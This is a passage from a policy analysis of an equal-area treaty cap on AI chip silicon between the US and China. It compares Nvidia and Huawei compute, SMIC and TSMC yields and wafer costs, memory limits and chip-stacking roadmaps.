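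*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the lowest figure, the equivalent of 390,000 H200s for all of China. An H200 has the same compute as an H100. The figure is the average of two forecasts, and neither counts the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's output in Epoch AI's estimate.

Errors in the chip counts mostly cancel out of the fourfold figure. If Huawei made twice as many chips in the same proportions, its area and its compute would both double, and the gap per square millimetre would still be fourfold. Errors in the mix of chips can change the figure much more. Nvidia's advantage per square millimetre would be 2.3 times if it sold only B300s, and eight or nine times if it sold only Rubins.

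### A cap at Huawei's present area

Suppose a treaty limited each side to 1.43 billion mm² a year, and treat Nvidia and Huawei for now as if they were the whole of each country's industry. Nvidia would have to give up 85 percent of its silicon. With its current mix of chips it would make 3.5 million H100-equivalents, four times Huawei's 0.88 million. This can be compared with four alternatives, two of which start from the same numbers:

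| Arrangement | Leader's area (billion mm²) | Laggard's area (billion mm²) | Leader's compute (million H100-equivalents) | Laggard's compute (million H100-equivalents) | Leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal area | 1.43 | 1.43 | 3.5 | 0.88 | 4× |
| Equal compute | 0.36 | 1.43 | 0.88 | 0.88 | none |
| Today's output, or a freeze at that level | 9.4 | 1.43 | 23 | 0.88 | 26× |
| No agreement, in 2028 | not estimated | not estimated | nearly 100 | about 1 | about 100× |

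The laggard has the same compute in the first three rows, and only the leader's changes.

**Equal compute.** If the treaty instead limited each side to 0.88 million H100-equivalents, the leader would need only a quarter of the laggard's silicon to reach the limit. An equal-area cap favors the leader by comparison, because it allows the leader four times as much compute as this limit would.

Compared with the two companies' 2026 output, the equal-area cap favors the laggard. It cuts the leader's advantage from 26-fold to fourfold and does not reduce the laggard's output that year.

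**A freeze** would hold both sides to what they make now. In the first year this looks the same as having no treaty, but it would lock in the present gap. The laggard's allowance is 1.43 billion mm² under either a freeze or an equal cap, while the leader's is 6.6 times larger under the freeze. An American negotiator should therefore prefer a freeze, and a Chinese one should prefer an equal cap.

Compared with no agreement, the cap would barely limit the laggard up to 2028 but would prevent most of the leader's growth. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Huawei would make about one million if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. At Huawei's 2026 density, a million H100-equivalents takes 1.6 billion mm², only slightly above the cap.

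The result changes in a scenario that Epoch AI calls optimistic, in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Even if Huawei had doubled its compute per square millimetre by then, making 12 million would take nearly 10 billion mm² of silicon, seven times the cap. A Chinese government that believed in that scenario would be giving up a large future industry by accepting the cap.

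The fourfold lead also assumes that Nvidia would keep its present mix of chips, which is unlikely. If silicon were rationed, Nvidia would do better to drop the B300 and use its whole allowance for Rubins. The 1.43 billion mm² is enough for about 890,000 of them, fewer than the roughly 1.5 million implied by Epoch AI's 2026 totals. They would supply nearly 8 million H100-equivalents, about nine times Huawei's output. Nvidia would then have lost 85 percent of its silicon but only two-thirds of its compute. Huawei couldn't make a similar gain by changing its mix, because the 910C and the 950 have almost the same compute per square millimetre at these formats.

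### Higher and lower caps

A cap binds a state if it stops the state from making what it otherwise would. With C as the cap in billions of square millimetres, and with 2026 output and chip mixes, the leader's advantage in compute is:

lead = 4 × min(C, 9.4) ÷ min(C, 1.43)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Below 1.43 the cap binds both sides, C cancels, and the lead stays fourfold.

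Between 1.43 and 9.4 billion mm², the cap binds only the leader, and the lead grows in proportion to the cap. With a cap of 5 billion mm², Nvidia would make about 12 million H100-equivalents and Huawei would still make 0.88 million, a 14-fold lead. Nvidia would give up a little under half its silicon, while Huawei would use less than a third of its allowance. Above 9.4 billion mm², the cap binds neither company and the lead stays at 26-fold.

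So with these chips, an equal-area cap never eliminates the leader's existing lead or widens it. The size of the cap determines where the lead falls between fourfold and 26-fold. A debate about whether equal area is fair in principle could easily miss this, since a cap of 10 billion mm² would set the same limit for both states but change nothing in 2026.

A high cap might still be worth something to the laggard, because its unused allowance would give it room to grow while the leader had none. How soon China could use that room depends mostly on memory chips.

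### Why memory limits China more than logic

SMIC can already make far more logic dies than Huawei can pair with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that Chinese factories could make enough dies for more than five million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 6.7 billion mm² of logic, 4.7 times Huawei's actual area and 70 percent of Nvidia's. They put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and thought a single-digit percentage of it could supply more than a million Ascend dies. But they expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce only about two million HBM stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

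Huawei has got around the shortage by buying foreign HBM while it could and by giving the 950PR cheaper memory that is probably not HBM. Patel and colleagues count 13 million foreign stacks that reached China, seven million of them from Samsung in the month between Washington announcing its HBM controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. The 950PR's memory is the main reason Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million chips is so much higher than the earlier one. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million use Chinese HBM, and their logic adds up to 0.19 billion mm², or 13 percent of Huawei's area.

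A cap on logic area would therefore limit something China has in surplus. Until China's memory supply grows, a cap at or above 1.43 billion mm² would change American output but leave Chinese output roughly the same. The cap would also count all the silicon in the 950PR, which accounts for 42 percent of Huawei's area, even though slow memory restricts what that silicon can do.

The American controls on HBM would matter more to China than the cap. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls during the 2025 trade talks, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines. A treaty that left the HBM controls in place would give China an allowance that it could not fill with good chips. If Washington relaxed them in the treaty, Huawei could fill a larger allowance quickly because SMIC already has the capacity to make the dies.

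Surplus logic also makes a cap harder to enforce. If the cap counts only dies in finished chips, a state can stockpile bare dies and add memory later. Huawei has already done this with Ascend dies from TSMC. It obtained more than 2.9 million of them, or about 1.9 billion mm², which is more than a full year's allowance under a cap of 1.43 billion mm². Patel and colleagues also expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 chips in total that year. An output cap would have to count dies as they leave the factory, or inspectors would have to count the stockpiles.

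Memory matters on the American side too. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026, which would be much more than its logic could use under a tight area cap. Because HBM doesn't count toward the cap, Nvidia could put more or faster memory beside each die, as long as the die's edges have room to connect it. The leader's chips would then get better at memory-limited work without using more of its area allowance.

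An area cap may start to seriously constrain China as memory becomes less scarce, because Huawei will then want more logic for each gigabyte. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and expects that gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to nine times.

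### What a fourfold lead is worth

The leader's advantage would matter less if capability rose slowly with compute. Suppose capability rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. A 26-fold lead is 4.7 doublings and a fourfold lead is two, so a cap at Huawei's present area would remove a little over half of the leader's advantage in capability, while cutting its silicon by 85 percent.

Another way to judge the lead is to ask how long the laggard would take to make it up. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace a fourfold gap is worth about ten months. Under a cap, though, the laggard could not keep multiplying its compute, and would have to rely on better algorithms. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the compute needed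 to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. The delay in years is the logarithm of the lead divided by the logarithm of the yearly rate:

| Lead in compute | Delay if compute grows 5× a year | Delay if needed compute falls 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4× (equal area, current chips) | 10 months | 15 months |
| 9× (equal area, leader makes only Rubins) | 16 months | 24 months |
| 26× (2026 output) | 24 months | 36 months |

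Here the laggard has the same algorithms as the leader and puts the same share of its compute into training. If the leader's companies kept their methods secret, the delay would be longer.

Algorithmic progress would probably remain possible under a cap. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations used in training two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the hardware used to develop each one. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. The study leaves out failed experiments, and the hardware researchers use to develop innovations has roughly doubled each year. If that trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, while both sides would have hundreds of thousands under the caps considered here.

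National totals may also exaggerate the lead in training. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China doesn't need parity if it can gather enough compute for one laboratory to match the best American ones. Huawei's 2026 output is larger than the roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents in the Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle, Indiana. Under the cap, China could in principle equip one site of that size each year and the United States five. Having five sites doesn't make a single training run five times better, particularly if competing companies own them.

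The lead would matter more for running models than for training them. With four times the compute, a country can run about four times as many copies of the same model to write software, do research or analyze intelligence, and these returns don't shrink the way returns to training may. In Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips improved in memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Counting H100-equivalents therefore probably understates what the leader gets from the newest chips. A fourfold lead is large if governments mostly care about how much AI they can put to use, but it amounts to about a year if they care about who first trains a model with some dangerous ability.

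### Other chip makers, and chips already installed

Nvidia and Huawei account for only part of their countries' supply. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Google, AMD and Amazon together shipped about half as much compute as Nvidia in the last quarter of 2025. If the same proportion held through 2026, American designers would make about 34 million H100-equivalents rather than 23 million. Google's share may well be larger now, since its chips came to two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

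Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's domestic AI compute, which would put the Chinese total near 1.1 million. The compute gap between the two industries would then be about 31-fold instead of 26-fold. The area gap is harder to adjust because it depends on the die sizes of all the other chips.

Imports matter more for China's position. CNAS calculates that the January 2026 export rule would let China buy almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, though Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that the chips could not enter. An H200 has twice the compute per square millimetre of Huawei's output. If the cap limited what each side holds, and China could fill its 1.43 billion mm² with H200s, it would have about 1.75 million H100-equivalents. If the American side held Nvidia's current mix of chips, the leader's advantage would fall from fourfold to twofold. The leader could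 therefore narrow the compute gap by selling chips, without changing the cap.

The starting point depends on whether the cap applies to holdings or yearly output. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. This sevenfold gap is smaller than the 26-fold gap between the two companies' output in 2026 because China bought or smuggled many Nvidia chips in earlier years.

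A cap on yearly output would not limit those old chips. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, so the American stock was very roughly 14 million and the Chinese stock two million. If the United States had then added 3.5 million a year and China 0.88 million, and no chips had worn out, the American lead would have fallen from sevenfold to a little over fivefold after three years, and then slowly approached fourfold.

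A cap on holdings would take effect immediately, but an equal cap set near China's level would require the United States to scrap or export most of its installed chips. It would also penalize China for holding chips that provide little computing power for their area, and China would want to discard those first. CSIS projected that China would have 1.9 million of Nvidia's cut-down H20s and similar chips by the end of 2025. If all of them were H20s, they would contain about 1.5 billion mm² of logic, more than Huawei's whole output for 2026, but supply only about 0.28 million H100-equivalents.

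No one outside China knows exactly how large its stock of AI chips is. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's compute. If those were all H100s, the median estimate would amount to 0.54 billion mm² of silicon. To comply with a cap on holdings, China would have to declare chips that its companies obtained in breach of American law, and Washington would have to decide whether to let it keep them.

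## Does equal area mean equal industrial effort?

If an equal-area cap is meant to allow each side the same amount of work, a fourfold gap in compute doesn't make it unfair. There is a good case that equal area does mean equal work. SMIC and TSMC start from the same 300-millimetre wafers and process them in the same kind of factory. As Patel, Ahmad and Xie pointed out in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (2023), SMIC could then still import the lithography model that TSMC had used to bring its 7-nanometre process to over 100,000 wafers a month. By their account, SMIC already had well over 30 advanced machines of this type, though American and Dutch rules have since restricted further sales. Both companies are short of capacity, so making AI chips leaves less silicon for other customers.

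The evidence of scarcity is strong for TSMC. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, reports that TSMC's chief executive put demand for 3-nanometre wafers at three times supply, and that some customers were offering double the usual price. The processes used to make the H200, Blackwell and Rubin share 85 to 90 percent of their tools, so old and new chips compete for the same factory space. When Nvidia halted H200 production for China in early 2026, it moved the capacity to Rubin.

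SMIC also looks short of capacity. It ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026), though the utilization figure includes its older processes. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call this shortage a more immediate constraint on China than chip design.

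Even the prices of finished chips seem to fit the argument. Epoch AI puts the B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for the 950DT, which has no authoritative price. The B300 has twice the logic area, so both chips come to about $25 per square millimetre. The match is partly luck, because the 950DT's price is an assumption and the B300's includes Nvidia's profit. Testing the argument properly requires looking at what happens to the wafer during manufacturing.

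### Patterning steps, equipment and energy

TSMC prints the finest layers of its N5 and N3 processes with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, while SMIC relies on multi-patterning with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. In the Kirin phone chip, Ahmad and Wagner found signs of quadruple patterning in the transistor fins and the tightest wiring layer, and double patterning in the next two wiring layers. They conclude that SMIC's N+3 falls short of TSMC's N6 on cost and maturity.

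Counts of the extra steps vary in quality. *The Fab visualizations*, an unsigned online book, gives about nine exposure steps with EUV at 7 nanometres and 30 to 34 with DUV, but cites only "industry estimates". TSMC's first 7-nanometre process did not use EUV either, so TSMC once needed the extra steps too. SMIC may also have limited the number of exposures. A forum post on SemiWiki suggests that SMIC could print N+3's hardest layers with four exposures, as many as on N+2, if it has the right masking materials. A patent application described in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by the lithography specialist Frederick Chen, combines two functions in one mask to keep the number of exposures down.

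The cost of a wafer rises less than in proportion to the number of passes, because lithography is only part of the work. In 2023 Patel and colleagues estimated that making a 5-nanometre-class process without EUV would add 55 to 60 percent to lithography costs. Lithography is about 30 percent of the total, so the whole process would cost roughly 20 percent more, not counting any loss of yield. Some specialists doubt that avoiding EUV adds cost on every layer. A 2024 article on SemiWiki argues that two DUV exposures are much cheaper than one EUV exposure, and that four are cheaper than two EUV exposures.

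The capital cost of each unit of monthly capacity is the measure with the least data. Neither company breaks down its spending that way. TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $52 billion to $56 billion, according to 董, in *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, but that covers every node. Machine time is a rough substitute. Patel and colleagues assumed in 2023 that each of SMIC's advanced DUV machines could print about 165 layers an hour, and that a 7-nanometre wafer needed 60. A machine running without a break would then serve about 2,000 wafers a month:

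165 × 24 × 30 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,980

If each wafer needed ten more passes, the same machine could process only about 1,700 wafers, and SMIC would need a sixth more machines for the same output. TSMC needs fewer passes but uses much more expensive machines, so it isn't clear which company needs more capital per wafer.

Energy use doesn't clearly put SMIC at a disadvantage either. According to the SemiWiki article, two DUV exposures use half the energy of one EUV exposure, and four use just under 85 percent. These figures are for patterning one layer, and making a whole wafer includes many other steps that use energy. They give no reason to think a SMIC wafer takes more energy than a TSMC one, though SMIC may have to process more wafers.

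### Yield

A factory's defects fall more or less at random across the wafer. If D is the average number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of a die, the chance that a die has none is given by the Poisson formula:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI applies this to the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor that SMIC makes on N+2, assuming that 70 percent of the dies work. That gives a defect density of:

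D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 137 ≈ 0.0026 per mm², or 0.26 per cm²

At this defect density, the yield is e^(−2.08), or about 12 percent, for an 800 mm² die and e^(−1.04), or about 35 percent, for a 400 mm² die. Using 400 mm² dies in the Ascend 950 nearly triples Huawei's yield.

The 70 percent is an assumption, and a 2023 estimate is more favorable. Patel and colleagues reported hearing from Chinese sources that SMIC's defect density was about 0.14 per cm², roughly twice that of TSMC's N5 and N6. If TSMC's is 0.07, an 800 mm² TSMC die and a 400 mm² SMIC die have the same yield, 57 percent, because the SMIC die has twice the defect density but half the area.

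To turn yields into wafers, one also has to allow for the partial dies lost around the edge. A common approximation for a 300-millimetre wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ 70,700 ÷ A − 942 ÷ √(2A)

This gives about 65 dies of 800 mm² per wafer, or 143 of 400 mm². The table shows how many wafers it would take to fill a cap of 1.43 billion mm², Huawei's approximate output in 2026, with working dies of each size.

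| Factory and die size | Defects per cm² | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Wafers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 800 mm² | 0.07 | 57% | 37 | 48,000 |
| SMIC, 400 mm² | 0.14 | 57% | 82 | 44,000 |
| SMIC, 400 mm² | 0.26 | 35% | 51 | 71,000 |
| SMIC, 666 mm² (the 910C's die) | 0.26 | 18% | 14 | 151,000 |
| SMIC, 800 mm² | 0.26 | 12% | 8 | 221,000 |

To match the working silicon area of Nvidia's chips with the 950, SMIC would need between 10 percent fewer wafers than TSMC and nearly 50 percent more, depending on the estimate used for SMIC. If Huawei copied Nvidia's die size on SMIC's weaker process, SMIC would need over four times as many wafers as TSMC. A cap could count either processed or working silicon. If it counted processed silicon, equal caps would leave Huawei with about two-thirds of Nvidia's working area on the less favorable SMIC estimate.

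Press reports mostly support the less favorable estimate. Only about one in five AI chips that SMIC makes for the Chinese designer Cambricon meets its targets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*. A report reposted in SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year* gave an expected yield of about 30 percent for SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process. Both figures are hard to interpret without a die size. At 0.26 defects per cm², a die of about 620 mm² would be expected to yield 20 percent, but that yield would be very poor for a phone chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* casts doubt on an earlier report of a 20 percent yield for Huawei's 910B, on the grounds that making the chip at that rate would be uneconomical.

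The formula also counts every flawed die as waste, but Huawei and Nvidia can save many dies that have a single defect by switching off some cores. Real yields are therefore probably higher than the table's for both companies, and Huawei gains more if it has more flawed dies to save. However, newer processes could lower yields. The 2023 figure is for N+2, and the 950 probably uses the newer N+3, which had less time to mature. TSMC's N3 is also newer than N5 and may have more defects than the 0.07 used here.

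### Wafer prices

TSMC doesn't comment on its prices, so these figures come from customers, analysts and the trade press. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives about $15,000 for an N5 or N4 wafer. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) gives around $20,000 for N3. In August 2026 董 put the starting price of N2 at $30,000, 10 to 20 percent above N3. That would mean N3 had risen from $20,000 to between $25,000 and $27,000, which is more than the 15 percent increase the same article reports for N3, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

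SMIC's N+3 wafers may cost up to 50 percent more than TSMC's 5-nanometre wafers, or up to $22,500 each, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025). The 20 percent estimate from 2023 gives $18,000. Neither estimate is based on SMIC's actual N+3 production, and both assume a 5-nanometre process denser than N+3. The table omits N+2 because it has no reported price.

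Dividing each price by the working silicon on a wafer gives the cost of the logic:

| Process and die size | Wafer price (reported or estimated) | Working silicon per wafer (mm²) | Cost per working mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N5, 800 mm² | $15,000 | 29,600 | $0.51 |
| TSMC N3, 800 mm² | $20,000–27,000 | 29,600 | $0.68–0.91 |
| TSMC N2, 800 mm² | $30,000 | 29,600 | $1.01 |
| SMIC N+3, 400 mm² | $18,000–22,500 | 20,200–32,800 | $0.55–1.11 |

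The TSMC rows all use N5's yield, which is generous to N2.

Denser nodes cost more per wafer, which raises the leader's cost per square millimetre as its chips improve. Multi-patterning and lost dies raise the laggard's cost too. A working square millimetre from SMIC costs between 1.1 and 2.2 times as much as one made on TSMC's N5, the node Nvidia uses for most of its 2026 chips. Compared with TSMC's N3, the two effects roughly cancel, and SMIC's cost is between 0.6 and 1.6 times TSMC's.

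The worst reported figures for SMIC would widen the gap. TrendForce's report also gives SMIC's 5-nanometre yield as a third of TSMC's. With wafers that cost 50 percent more, each working square millimetre would be 4.5 times as expensive as on TSMC's N5. But the yield gap is narrower for smaller dies, so Huawei avoids much of this extra cost by using small ones.

Equal area is therefore not quite equal effort, and the laggard usually puts more effort into each square millimetre. Capping spending on wafers instead of area would not help a laggard that wants parity in compute, because Nvidia could then buy 1.1 to 2.2 times as much N5 silicon as Huawei bought from SMIC. With B300s, Nvidia's lead in 8-bit compute would grow from 2.2-fold to between 2.4-fold and 4.8-fold. If Nvidia used its whole allowance for Rubins on N3, the two caps would allow nearly the same area, but its lead in compute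 would then be about ninefold.

### What prices leave out

Prices are a poor guide to effort when customers are competing for capacity. Culpium's newsletter article *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* (2026) describes TSMC managers telling sales staff to find ways to charge more after memory makers had raised their own prices. TSMC's prices rose about 5 to 10 percent on every process from 7 nanometres down, though the wafers had not changed. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, reports a further rise of 5 to 10 percent for advanced nodes in 2027, plus a premium of 10 to 15 percent for customers who want extra capacity. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) gives a similar figure. SMIC is also raising prices, and government subsidies cover some of its costs. A treaty that measured effort in money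 would have to adjust for these price changes and subsidies, which do not change the area of a wafer.

Logic wafers also cost only $0.51 to $1.11 per square millimetre, which is 2 to 4 percent of the $25 per square millimetre that the finished chips sell for. The rest pays for memory, packaging, testing, design and profit. An area cap directly limits the logic wafers but is a poor measure of the industrial work that goes into the other inputs, and Huawei's scarcest input is memory.

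### Effort relative to the size of the industry

A smaller chip industry has to use a larger share of its capacity to make the same area. Patel and colleagues forecast 60,000 advanced wafers a month for SMIC in 2026. Nikkei Asia put China's output of relatively advanced chips at less than 20,000 wafers in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within two years, as quoted in Improve the News' *Will SMIC begin mass production of 5nm or 5nm class logic chips*. Filling the 1.43 billion mm² cap with 950s would take 3,700 to 5,900 wafers a month, which is 6 to 10 percent of 60,000 or 18 to 30 percent of 20,000.

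On the lower estimate, AI chips would also compete seriously with Huawei's phones. Making thirty million phone processors of 137 mm² at a 70 percent yield would take about 93,000 wafers a year, more than the AI chips would need. Huawei would still have spare logic capacity relative to its memory supply, but only if SMIC gave it priority over other chip designers.

TSMC would need only about 4,000 wafers a month to reach the same cap, or 2 to 3 percent of the 140,000 to 200,000 a month that IFP expects from TSMC's N3 lines by the end of 2026. TSMC also planned to make 60,000 N2 wafers a month in 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Node Reportedly Set for 60K Monthly Output in 2026* (2025). The laggard would therefore commit a share of its advanced capacity two to fifteen times as large as the leader's.

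A cap proportional to industry size, under which each side commits the same share, would heavily favor the leader. TSMC had 73 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and SMIC had 5 percent, according to Counterpoint figures that 董 cites. If Huawei's allowance stayed at 1.43 billion mm², a cap in those proportions would give the leader 21 billion mm². That is more than twice what Nvidia makes now, so the treaty would not limit Nvidia at all in 2026. A laggard that argues from relative effort would do better to ask for a larger allowance than the leader's because it is catching up, but that is an argument about need.

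Allowances could instead be proportional to the size of each economy. America's economy is about one and a half times as large as China's at market exchange rates, but smaller than China's after adjusting for price levels. Depending on the measure, the leader would have between three and six times the laggard's compute, compared with four times under equal area. It is hard to see why economic size should set the allowance, though, because the logic wafers would be a negligible expense for either country. Even at $22,500 each, 71,000 wafers cost $1.6 billion, less than a hundredth of one percent of China's output.

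The comparison between factories also assumes that TSMC's effort is American. Most of its factories are in Taiwan, although it has promised to invest $265 billion in the United States. An equal-area cap would limit what Nvidia could order, and much of the lost work would be TSMC's, even though Taiwan might not be a party to the treaty. TSMC couldn't easily fill the gap with other customers, since AI chips will take about 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, according to an estimate cited by IFP. SMIC would also lose orders, but that loss would fall entirely on China.

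## How would the advantage change as chips improve under a fixed cap?

An area cap doesn't limit performance density, so both sides could have more compute with each new generation of chips. The leader's advantage would grow or shrink depending on whose density rose faster.

### How fast performance density rises

Del Sozzo and colleagues tracked 102 Nvidia data-center chips released between 2007 and 2025. Their speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years. The speed of each year's fastest chip doubled every 1.32 years, or grew by 69 percent a year.

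These are speeds per chip, and the study treats a package with several dies as one chip, so part of the growth comes from using more silicon. Nvidia's 2007 chip had a die of about 480 mm², and the B300 has 1,600 mm², an increase of about 7 percent a year. The speed of the fastest chips per square millimetre grew by about 58 percent a year, doubling every year and a half.

Some of this growth came from changes that Nvidia can't repeat. It added 16-bit hardware in 2016 and specialized tensor cores in 2017, which together made its chips roughly ten times as fast at 16 bits. Growth since then has been uneven. Performance density at the longer number formats rose 3.7-fold from the A100 in 2020 to the B300 in 2025, or 30 percent a year. Including Rubin raises the average since 2020 to about 55 percent a year, if Rubin does half as many operations at 8 bits as at 4.

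If density grew by 30 to 55 percent a year, a cap would hold the leader's compute down for only a few years. Under a cap of 1.43 billion mm² a year, about what Huawei makes now, an Nvidia that made only Rubins would return to its actual 2026 output of compute in four years at the slower rate, or two and a half at the faster one. To hold the leader's compute steady, the cap would have to shrink by 23 to 35 percent every year.

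Huawei's performance density has risen by less than 3 percent a year since 2019. If both companies' past rates continued, the leader's advantage would double every two to three years. Huawei plans to improve much faster, but its plans depend heavily on using more silicon.

### Huawei's roadmap uses more silicon per chip

Huawei plans to double the speed of its Ascend chips with each generation. Its 2025 roadmap, listed in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, gives 2 petaflops at 4 bits for the Ascend 950, 4 for the 960 in 2027 and 8 for the 970 in 2028. Huawei has since brought the first version of the 960 forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and promised further doublings in 2028 and 2029, according to 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布*.

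Very little of the fourfold gain can come from better manufacturing. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make Huawei's 960 on N+3, the same process as the 950, and the 970 probably on N+4, which raises transistor density by about 20 percent, to 137 million per square millimetre. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei must get most of the gain from larger dies or more dies in each package.

Adding silicon is a sensible way to build a faster chip when there is no cap, but under an area cap it achieves almost nothing, because a chip with twice the silicon uses twice the allowance. If Huawei relied only on more silicon and the 20 percent gain from N+4, the 970 would need about 2,640 mm² of logic, and its performance density would be only a fifth higher than the 950's.

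### Stacked logic

Chip makers can also put one logic die on top of another, which gives a chip more transistors without making it wider. They join the dies by hybrid bonding, in which copper pads on the two surfaces fuse directly. The pads are much smaller than the solder bumps inside HBM stacks, so many more signals can pass between the layers.

Huawei calls its version LogicFolding. It splits a block of circuitry across two layers, so that signals can take a short vertical path between layers instead of a long wire across one. Huawei's first folded chip is a phone processor. HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) reports that it is already in the company's Mate 90 Pro Max phones. Huawei says that folding raised transistor density by about 55 percent and cut power use by 41 percent.

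Those density figures count the transistors in both layers but only the area of one. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* gives the core die area of the new phone chip as 62.5 percent of its predecessor's. If both layers are that size, their combined area is 125 percent of the predecessor's. The new chip would therefore count for over a third less than its predecessor under a treaty that measured footprint, but a quarter more under one that measured every layer.

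The cap as defined here covers the total area of logic dies, including every layer. But an inspector who measured chips from above would count only their footprints. X-rays could help, since Ahmad and Wagner used them to estimate the size of stacked memory dies inside a phone chip's package without cutting it open. Factory records would be another check, because each layer starts as a separate wafer.

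Nvidia plans to stack logic in AI chips before Huawei does. Its Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly have two layers made on TSMC's A16 process, with more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. Huawei's first folded Ascend, the 990, is due in 2030. Ahmad and Wagner convert Huawei's density targets to the standard measure and get 215 million transistors per square millimetre for 2030 and 295 million for 2031. These targets are for phone chips, so using them for the Ascend favours Huawei.

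| Year | Leader (million transistors per mm² of footprint) | Laggard | Leader's density advantage by footprint | By layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Rubin, one layer, 224 | Ascend 950, one layer, 113 | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| 2028 | Feynman, two layers, 500 | Ascend 970, one layer, 137 | 3.6× | 1.8× |
| 2030 | Feynman, two layers, 500 | Ascend 990, two layers, 215 | 2.3× | 2.3× |
| 2031 | Feynman, two layers, 500 | Huawei's target, 295 | 1.7× | 1.7× with two layers, 2.5× with three |

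The counting rule matters most from 2028 to 2030, when only Nvidia's chips would be stacked and counting by footprint would roughly double the leader's advantage. Once both sides used two layers, the two rules would give the same ratio. The last two rows assume that Nvidia stays on Feynman, although Epoch AI thinks it could be shipping a successor by 2030.

The leader may not have to wait until 2028. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that AMD's MI450X, which stacks a TSMC N2 die on an N3P die, reaches about 460 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint in 2026. That is four times the density of SMIC's N+3 and more than Huawei's target for 2031.

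China would therefore want every layer counted at first. Its interest could change after 2030 if Huawei learned to stack three or more layers while American designers stopped at two. A treaty signed in 2027 would need a rule that both sides could still accept if their positions reversed.

### Why a folded Ascend is harder than a folded phone chip

A stack works only if both of its layers work. Epoch AI estimates that if 70 percent of single 137 mm² phone dies work, about half the stacks made from them would work, compared with about 1 percent for 800 mm² dies. The same assumptions give about 12 percent for the 400 mm² dies in the Ascend 950, so SMIC would throw away about seven stacks for every one it kept. A cap on finished chips would not count the discarded stacks, but making them would use up SMIC's wafers.

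Factories can avoid much of the loss by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones. It isn't clear that Huawei can do this. TechSoda quotes the Taiwanese professor B.W. Yang, who says that strict export controls on the machines for bonding individual dies led Huawei to bond whole wafers instead. But Epoch AI lists the machines for both methods as uncontrolled.

Heat is also a problem, because stacking puts two layers of hot circuitry where there was one. A phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds. If a stacked Ascend had to run more slowly to stay cool, its compute would rise by less than its transistor count. The same limit would apply to Feynman.

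### The lead in compute in 2028

Transistor density is only part of the leader's advantage. Rubin already has at least eight times the Ascend 950's performance density at 4 bits, although its transistors are only twice as dense. The table shows the estimated lead in 2028 for three versions of the Ascend 970 that all reach 8 petaflops. The estimates assume that Feynman gets as much compute from each transistor as Rubin does.

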